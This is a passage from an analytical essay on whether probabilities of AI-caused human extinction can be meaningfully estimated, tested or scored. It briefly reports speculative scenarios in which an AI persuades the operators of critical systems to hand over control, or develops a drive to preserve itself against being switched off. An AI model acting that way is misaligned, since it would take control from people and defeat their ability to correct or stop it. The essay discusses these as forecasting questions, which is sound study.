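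The author then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The essay's headline estimate was their geometric mean, 1.6%, a type of average that gives low values more influence than the ordinary mean does. But the ordinary mean was about 15%.

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose that a disaster needs two steps, and that for each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Picking an answer at random for each step gives four equally likely results:

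- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The median and geometric mean are both 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25%. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and no later answer can raise it, because even a step that is certain only multiplies the result by one. So most combinations come out low, while a few come out very high and raise the mean.

It matters which of these someone reports as "the risk". Imagine 400 planets like Earth, 100 for each of the four results. On average, the groups lose 1, 9, 9 and 81 planets, or 100 of the 400. Someone who doesn't know which group her planet is in should therefore put her chance of disaster at 25%, even though the risk is 9% or less on three quarters of the planets. By the same reasoning, anyone who takes the essay's simulation at face value should put the probability of catastrophe at about 15%, not 1.6%. The essay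 accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. Its other claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, does follow from the simulation.

Some forecasters use geometric averages to pool different people's opinions, and 1.6% could be defensible as a summary of that kind. But the simulation combines one person's answer about alignment with another's about containment, so many of its results are opinions that no respondent holds. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%.

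The simulation also assumes that the steps are independent, and not knowing the design causes the most trouble here. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. It gives the example of whole brain emulation, which would change both the date of AGI and the difficulty of alignment if it turned out to be the best way to build AGI.

In the two-step example, suppose that respondents disagree because they expect different routes, and that the two routes are equally likely. If both steps have a 90% chance on one route and a 10% chance on the other, only the 81% and 1% results can occur, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. If instead each route makes a different step likely, with a 90% chance for that step and 10% for the other, both routes give 9%, so the mean falls to 9%. The average answer to each question is 50% in both cases. Separate estimates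 for each step, however sensible, therefore can't determine the overall risk unless respondents also say which route they have in mind.

### Asking people for their judgment

Forecasters can also ask well-informed people for their estimates instead of calculating one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-executed attempt to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over several months with superforecasters and with experts on AI and other risks, and paid participants for persuading each other. More than 100 people took part, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the researchers. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%.

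The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Although participants argued for months and had the prospect of payment, their estimates converged little, and the organizers reported that few people changed their minds.

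Scott Alexander had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he wrote that the tournament's low numbers were in some sense great news, and asked whether people should lower their estimates in response. That depends on what the participants knew that others don't. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built powerful AI. They found speculation instead, such as that an AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. We can learn little about which of these stories to believe from how well a forecaster predicts elections.

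Those stories are partly guesses about what kind of machine people will build. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts who pictured future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who pictured an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself were more worried. Only 27% of all the experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, so many of them were judging a machine that they didn't think current methods could produce.

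This survey is small, only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and a correlation doesn't show which belief came first. Someone who is already worried may naturally picture an agent. Still, the survey suggests that experts who give different probabilities may be imagining different systems rather than assessing the same danger differently.

Estimates also depend on how researchers ask the question. titotal describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for a "1-in-X" chance. The median answer became 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. AI experts might give steadier answers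 than these members of the public, but opinions that change this much with the wording can't be based on much evidence or reasoning.

In the largest survey of specialists, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One of several versions of the extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This version covers more than extinction and sets no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and the high ones pull it up. Reports can accurately say either that the typical researcher gives 5% or that researchers give 16% on average, and people often choose the figure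 that supports their case.

The estimate also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* surveyed the audience of a public event on the subject at Harvard, using a slightly modified version of the same question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, so it wasn't a random sample. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder form of this selection bias in all such surveys, because believing that AI can change the world is a common reason for becoming an AI researcher, and worrying about AI is a common reason for taking up forecasting. That seems plausible, although people who build AI for a living also have reasons to believe that it's safe.

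### Asking 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question five times each (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much.

Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published results of the survey that Kauk took the question from, and developers use similar methods to shape how models answer. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations.

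A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 241 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. Adding a thousand models would hardly change it.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Kauk raises the possibility that some models have begun to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, but says that the data don't show this. One test would be to train a model without any published estimates and see what it answers. Even a language model that understood itself perfectly might know little about a superintelligence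 built in some other way.

### A route that nobody has thought of

A forecaster can include the design in the calculation by using the sum over routes from the previous section. To allow for surprises, she can add a route that nobody has described yet.

Suppose she gives scaled-up language models a 50% chance of producing the first superintelligence, with a 10% chance of extinction if they do. She gives world models a 30% chance, with a 20% chance of extinction. The remaining 20% goes to the unknown route, where the chance of extinction is *x*. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation behaves:

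0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2*x* = 11% + 0.2*x*

If she knows almost nothing about *x*, it might be anywhere from 0.1% to 90%. Her overall estimate then lies between 11% and 29%, which is a wide range but still rules out a good deal. The total can't fall below 11% however safe the unknown route is, so anyone who wants a lower figure has to argue that the routes she knows about are safer than she thinks.

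Now suppose she gives the unknown route an 80% chance, and scales the other two down to 12.5% and 7.5%:

0.125 × 10% + 0.075 × 20% + 0.8*x* = 2.75% + 0.8*x*

The same range for *x* now gives an overall estimate between 3% and 75%, which is close to useless. She could still produce a single number by choosing a middling value for *x*, such as 45%, which would make the total about 39%. But 36 of those 39 percentage points would come from her guess about a machine she can't describe.

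"Nobody knows how superintelligence will be built" can mean that a forecaster is torn between several known routes, or that she thinks it may be built by an unknown one. If she is torn between known routes and has some idea of the danger on each, she can still give a useful estimate. Her estimate becomes unreliable when she puts a lot of weight on an unknown route and knows little about the danger there.

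How much weight it deserves is a matter of judgment. Broad agreement on a short list of routes is a reason to keep it low. But if AI designs its own successors, nobody can say much about what they would be like, so most of the weight on that route probably belongs with *x*. So someone who expects AI to take over AI research before anyone builds a superintelligence is closer to the second calculation than the first, unless she has an argument about the danger that doesn't depend on the design.

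### Rough numbers and vague words

Forecasters know their numbers are rough, but many think it's better to give them anyway. Carlsmith says he offers probabilities because a phrase like "significant risk" communicates his view less well and makes it harder for others to disagree productively. One reader might take "significant" to mean 2% and another 40%. A critic who sees his six numbers can say which one she would change and by how much.

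Another argument is that a rough guess carries some information. titotal traces it to a blog post by Scott Alexander and illustrates it with the population of Tanzania. Most people don't know the figure, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so a listener learns more from even a bad guess than from "I don't know".

titotal's reply is that Tanzania is an easier case. Nobody will guess 20 billion, because people know roughly how large countries get. A probability of extinction has no such limits, since it could be one in ten or one in a billion, and nothing stops a bad guess from being wrong by a factor of a million. titotal thinks the estimates are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

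The forecasters seem right that numbers are clearer than words. If someone's opinion is "about 5%, but it could be 1% or 40%", saying so is more honest than saying "significant", and it lets others see how unsure she is. But this clarity doesn't give anyone else a reason to share her opinion, so it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the estimates lack a basis.

The gain in clarity also disappears when people don't say what a number refers to. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two high estimates from AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving might mean this decade or the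 next thousand years, and Williams might give a much lower overall figure if he expects governments to act. Neither number can be compared directly with the tournament's 3% by 2100.

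## Whether an extinction forecast can be refuted

Marc Andreessen's question about what would falsify an extinction forecast applies even when the forecaster says exactly what her number refers to. No single outcome can contradict a probability strictly between 0 and 1, whether the forecast is about AI, rain or a horse race. So nothing that happened to the hiker with only one mushroom could refute her 30%, and the same is true of a 30% chance of extinction.

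A single outcome can strictly falsify a forecast only if the forecast is 0% or 100%. By Andreessen's test, "AI will certainly not kill everyone" is therefore a more scientific claim than "the chance is 5%", even though only extinction would contradict it and no one would survive to observe that.

### Popper on probability

The test of falsifiability goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that scientists should deduce predictions from a theory and reject the theory if the predictions fail.

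Claims about probability don't fit this description. The claim that a coin is fair doesn't determine how a particular flip will land. It doesn't even rule out a hundred heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰. Popper accepted that probability statements are "impervious to strict falsification", which was a serious problem for him because physics is full of them.

Popper's solution was a practical rule that scientists should treat a result as refuting a theory if the theory makes that result extremely improbable. For example, anyone who sees a hundred heads in a row will conclude that the coin isn't fair. This conclusion doesn't follow logically, so someone has to decide how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. Popper also wanted the effect to be reproducible, so that one freak result wouldn't refute a good theory.

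The rule works well for coins because people can flip them repeatedly. If someone says that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, fifty heads in a hundred flips are enough to reject the claim. With a single event, the rule can reject only extreme forecasts. If the cut-off is 1 in 20, survival refutes forecasts that gave extinction more than a 95% chance, and extinction refutes forecasts that gave it less than 5%, but neither outcome refutes a forecast in between.

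Extinction forecasts also raise the question of what the probability of a single event means. Popper first understood probabilities as frequencies in long sequences of trials, so that a one-in-six chance on the next roll of a die is a claim about the sequence that the roll belongs to. It is unclear which sequence the first superintelligence would belong to, which is the reference-class problem again. Later, in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) treated the probability of a single event as a propensity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes propensities as objective properties of an experimental set-up, independent of what anyone thinks. On that view, a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on five even if someone rolls it once and then melts it. Extinction from superintelligence would also have a true chance, which would depend on the set-up, including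 the superintelligence's design. People who don't know the design wouldn't know the chance, but they could still be wrong about it.

### Alexander's defence of single-event probabilities

When most forecasters give a probability, they mean how likely they think an event is, given everything they know. Critics say that such numbers are made up when the event can't repeat, unlike the share of white balls in an urn, which anyone can check by drawing some out. Scott Alexander replies to these critics in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

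Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. Suppose the team gives a 17% chance that Congress will impeach a president. This number has useful properties that 38% would lack. Events that the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would arrive at roughly the same figure, and the team would change it sensibly as news came in. An oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks a number with these properties deserves to be called the chance of the event. If anyone objects on metaphysical grounds, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

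Alexander also distinguishes a probability from the amount of information behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who suspects that a coin is biased but has no idea which way should also say 50%, though she knows much less about that coin. Her probability describes the balance between the outcomes, and she can say separately how much evidence she has. Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment.

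Alexander seems right that single-event probabilities make sense, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. But the Samotsvety argument depends on the team's record of checked answers to many similar questions, which gives people reason to trust its 17%. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%, and nobody has checked how often he is right on such questions. Good forecasters don't converge on the number either. After months of argument, the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight.

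### What survival would show

A conditional forecast depends most on the design, so it is the natural one to try to test. Suppose a pessimist says there is a 95% chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence, and an optimist says 5%. Both expect humanity to survive a year in which nobody builds it, so survival that year is equally probable on either view, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The year is therefore not evidence for either forecast, and it doesn't show that the pessimist has been wrong so far.

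If a forecast has a date, survival past that date is evidence against it. Marcus Williams reportedly puts the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which leaves a 30% chance of survival. Someone who puts the risk at 1% leaves a 99% chance. If three years pass without regulation or a slowdown and humanity survives, that favours the second forecast by 3.3 to 1. But superintelligence may only be taking longer than Williams expected, so survival would be little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

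Now suppose that somebody builds a superintelligence and humanity survives. The optimist thought this had a 95% chance and the pessimist thought it had a 5% chance:

95% ÷ 5% = 19

Survival would favour the optimist over the pessimist by 19 to 1. A person who had found the optimist and the pessimist equally credible should then be 95% confident that the optimist had the better estimate. Extinction would favour the pessimist by the same ratio, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

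Only survivors can check an extinction forecast, so any surviving record will make optimists look more accurate, whoever was right. If a hundred planets each had a 50% chance of extinction, about fifty would survive, and historians on all of them would find that the optimist did better, even though the pessimist's forecast was no further from 50%.

Before the outcome is known, a low estimate is as hard to check as a high one. Even afterwards, survival would hardly help to distinguish between two low estimates. If humanity reaches 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

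Someone also has to decide when superintelligence has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% probability that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the 96% but think such a watered-down definition makes it nearly useless for policy. The 2022 tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which is easy to check but relies on one person's judgment.

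Forecasts can also change what happens. If the pessimist's 95% frightens developers into taking precautions and humanity then survives, the survival counts against her forecast, even if she was right about what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to illustrate the problem. If people were certain they could deflect any asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be about zero, but that wouldn't mean nobody needed to deflect one. Scientists can avoid this confusion by estimating the asteroid risk as if people did nothing. AI has no such baseline, because it doesn't exist unless people build it, and developers make it controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

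### Scoring the forecaster

If the outcome can't test the forecast, a track record might at least test the forecaster. A scoring rule grades each of her forecasts once the outcome is known. The two most common are:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

logarithmic score = ln(the probability she gave to what actually happened)

Lower Brier scores are better, as are logarithmic scores closer to zero. If humanity survived superintelligence, the optimist's Brier score would be 0.0025 and the pessimist's 0.9025. Their logarithmic scores would be −0.05 and −3.00. The difference between the logarithmic scores, 2.94, is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 19, so adding up these differences over many forecasts amounts to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

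Both rules are "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. For an event she thinks has a 30% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 0%.

A forecaster's score on one question is mostly luck, so judging her skill takes many scores. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says it takes about 100 questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

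Narayanan and Kapoor see several obstacles to using such a record to judge extinction forecasts. The first is that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would be no reason to believe her. They think extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

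### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Their second obstacle is that track records hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and many events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true chance. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true chance is lower, even if it is one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that such a flaw is "simply empirically undetectable".

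These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events in the example. G's flaw affects only 1% of her forecasts and worsens her score only slightly on each, while both scores vary a lot depending on which events each forecaster happens to get. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors. Including them gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so their conclusion holds for the case they describe.

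But tournaments can give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every event with a true chance of 1% or more, so luck on those events doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

Write ε for G's minimum, here 0.01, and *p* for the true chance of an event below that minimum. If the event happens, G's logarithmic score is better than F's by ln(ε/*p*). If it doesn't, F's is better by about ε − *p*. F's expected lead on that event is therefore about

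(ε − *p*) − *p* × ln(ε/*p*)

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which F has no lead, this comes to ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F is ahead overall, her expected lead has to be 1.645 times as large as the typical random variation in it. Calling that multiple *z*, the requirement is

number of forecasts ≈ *z*² × variance of the lead ÷ (average lead)²

| Score | Average lead | Variance | Forecasts needed | With ε = 0.01 |
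|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ε²/4 | ε²/4 | 4*z*²/ε² | about 108,000 |
| Brier | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 | 3*z*²/ε² | about 81,000 |

The formula assumes that the total lead follows a bell curve. The actual distribution is lopsided because few of the rare events happen, so the real requirements are somewhat higher, but still around a hundred thousand rather than a hundred million or a trillion.

Even that overstates the work needed, because F and G differ on only about a thousand of those events. F expects about five of the thousand to happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. In practice, nobody knows the true chances, but a tournament could pick questions about events that most of its forecasters give less than a 1% chance.

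G's flaw is also fairly mild. Of the events whose true chance is below 1%, nine in ten have a chance above 0.1%, so she seldom exaggerates by more than a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, but that forecaster would be easier to catch. If she gave 1% to 300 unrelated events of this kind, almost certainly none of them would happen. If 1% were the right figure, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

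A tournament with far more questions than usual could therefore show whether someone habitually exaggerates rare risks, but not whether she exaggerates the risk of extinction from AI. She might forecast a thousand floods, coups and bankruptcies very well and still be wildly wrong about AI. The correction weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about rare events, but not their argument that forecasting skill may not carry over to AI.

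They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates of rare risks. A forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. That goes too far, because her best choice is the mean of her range, as they say in a note. If she thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true chance, she should report 3.7%, which is above her median of 1% but well short of 10%. The mean is also the right estimate for a single event, for the same reason that someone who didn't know which of the 400 planets she lived on should use it.

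### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The last obstacle is that no organizer wants to wait until 2100 to award a prize, and nobody would be left to receive it after an extinction. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts instead. The organizers divide people with strong records into two separate teams, and a forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look hard for the truth, she should do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

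Forecasters could also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could win it by all saying zero. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Anna always does the research, that the others know someone will, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie would then lose by saying zero.

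The method can also go wrong if a forecaster ignores an obscure article she has read because she doubts that the other team has seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organizers would have to keep the teams anonymous.

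In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that prizes would go to the people with the best Brier scores, a second that prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a random draw would decide. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower was better and zero was the third group's average error. People who tried to match the superforecasters were therefore about as accurate as people who tried to predict the actual outcomes, though they did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

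This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort, but those questions had answers within four weeks, and people could look up plenty of data. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, each forecaster's research gives her an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. If everyone's research is wrong in the same direction, the method rewards people for sharing the mistake. That could easily happen with superintelligence, for example if all the forecasters picture a scaled-up language model and the first superintelligence is something else.

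Narayanan and Kapoor likewise doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction. They add that the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, has made the next one less informative. Forecasters now know the published medians, so they can predict each other's forecasts by adjusting those numbers a little.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, and that they made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once there was little risk of an embarrassing result. That may be right, but someone who sincerely thought that superintelligence was dangerous and decades away would also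 make extreme forecasts only about the distant future. And misjudging other participants' forecasts doesn't show that the worried participants misjudged AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more limited case for the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead would save a great many lives in expectation. This argument doesn't require knowing whether a forecast for 2100 is right.

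### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with the forecasts that 169 participants made in 2022. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

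| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but this is far too high because the results have a common cause, which is that AI in general improved faster than people expected.

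The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and in that field their higher expectations made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant couldn't beat simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2024 that anyone who relied on the tournament's extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually beat experts in the field. These results remove much of the reason for that preference, at least for AI.

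The results don't give much reason to prefer the experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is a weak test, because it takes a hundred or so questions to identify a good forecaster, and many of the 38 had nothing to do with AI. The AI questions were about how fast the technology would improve. Someone who underestimated this should probably raise her estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100, but she has learned much less about whether it would kill everyone.

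More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### What a blueprint would change

If somebody published a complete and correct blueprint for the first superintelligence tomorrow, engineers could build small versions and test them. Forecasters could see which past systems the design resembled and would have a better idea of whose track record was relevant. Reciprocal scoring would probably work better too, because research would be more likely to bring people closer to the truth.

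Even if we knew how superintelligence would be built, the first one would arrive only once. A 30% forecast of extinction would be compatible with either outcome, and extinction would leave nobody to check it. Scientists' estimate of the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity also couldn't be strictly refuted by any outcome this century, although they understand the physics. They have used data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. People trust the estimate anyway, because scientists can check the physics and the counts of small impacts that it depends on.

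The hiker couldn't identify any of her hundred mushrooms, but a laboratory could still refute her guesses. Extinction forecasts are hard to refute mainly because extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to record it. Not knowing how superintelligence will be built is a separate problem, because it makes the reasoning behind a forecast harder to test than the reasoning behind the asteroid estimate.

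## Whether ignorance supports a low probability

One argument for a low extinction probability is that nobody can test the reasoning behind a high one. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution, made a well-known argument of this kind in March 2023.

### "Radical agnosticism"

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen writes that nobody had any real idea what printing would change when it began, and that nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen would still choose to have it. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, is good at predicting the later ones.

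He concludes that the right response to a high estimate of extinction risk is "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". On this view, extinction from AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might describe. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they speculate from a blank slate, because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes a story in which everything ends easier to tell than one in which a transformed society holds together.

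Cowen has other reasons for pressing ahead with AI. He imagines critics asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He expects immense benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks. He also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and has funded some of it.

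Cowen says no one can foresee AI's effects, yet he expects the good to outweigh the bad "considerably", which is hard to reconcile with agnosticism. His examples of printing and fire also have the same weakness as LeCun's turbojet example, since he judges them with hindsight.

Extinction can also be likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely, because it could happen in many ways. Suppose AI could kill everyone in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.3% chance. Each would be a distant possibility, but the chance of extinction would be 30%. Every detailed story in which humanity flourishes is improbable too, but Cowen doesn't conclude from this that humanity is unlikely to flourish.

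### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He thinks people made this mistake for years about advanced AI. They had no idea when it would arrive, so they assumed it was decades away, and then AI improved faster than most of them expected.

People can express that kind of uncertainty with a spread of dates. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone this unsure has to take both an early and a late arrival seriously.

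In the autumn of 2026, Alexander made a similar point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, addressed to the psychologist, who doubts that AI is on course to wipe out humanity. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, such as just below human level. Ignorance alone doesn't place the limit far above human level either. To place it there, Alexander relies on evidence about AI that could still mislead him: each generation of GPT models has been better than the last.

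Alexander had trouble identifying the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three versions, using an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows who is aboard or what they want, but it would be strange to conclude from this that the ship is harmless.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should start from a very low base rate (the frequency of an event in past cases) and change their estimate only if they have strong evidence. Alexander replies that no alien starship has approached Earth before, so there is no base rate for what happens when one does. There is also no base rate for what happens when people build an AI smarter than themselves, because nobody has done it.

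Or Cowen may be treating extinction as one outcome among many. The aliens might want to study us, share their technology, buy uranium for their reactor or convert us to their religion, or they might be long dead. If someone lists a hundred such outcomes and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the risk appears to be 1%. Adding another hundred harmless outcomes would halve that figure, even though nothing about the ship had changed. Alexander objects that the outcomes on such a list aren't equally specific or equally likely.

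He also considers the rule that people should assign a claim zero probability until somebody proves it. He recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. A lack of evidence does justify a low estimate when the base rate is low. Most drugs don't cure cancer, so an untested drug probably doesn't.

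Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, uses aliens to make the opposite point. Talking to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he ranked extinction from AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". An alien landing is unlikely mainly because aliens would first have to reach us, but in Alexander's example astronomers can already see the ship. Kaplan's comparison therefore suits an estimate of the overall chance of extinction better than an estimate of the chance if superintelligence is built. It also leaves out that several companies are trying to build superintelligence.

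Alexander ended by asking what probability Cowen had in mind, since "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. Cowen's later statements suggest much the same outlook. Two months later, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) shared an interview in which he argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case. He told the magazine The Point that he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", as quoted in *Tyler Cowen* on Stanford's Book Haven blog. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. If he is right, and that advance leads to superintelligence, the chance of extinction depends almost entirely on how dangerous superintelligence turns out to be, a question on which he recommends agnosticism.

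### Inventions and successor species

A base rate depends on the reference class, and Alexander gives two that lead to opposite answers. None of the about one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

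Freitas-Groff's formula for inventions extends to cases where some extinctions have happened:

(number of extinctions + 0.5) ÷ (number of cases + 1)

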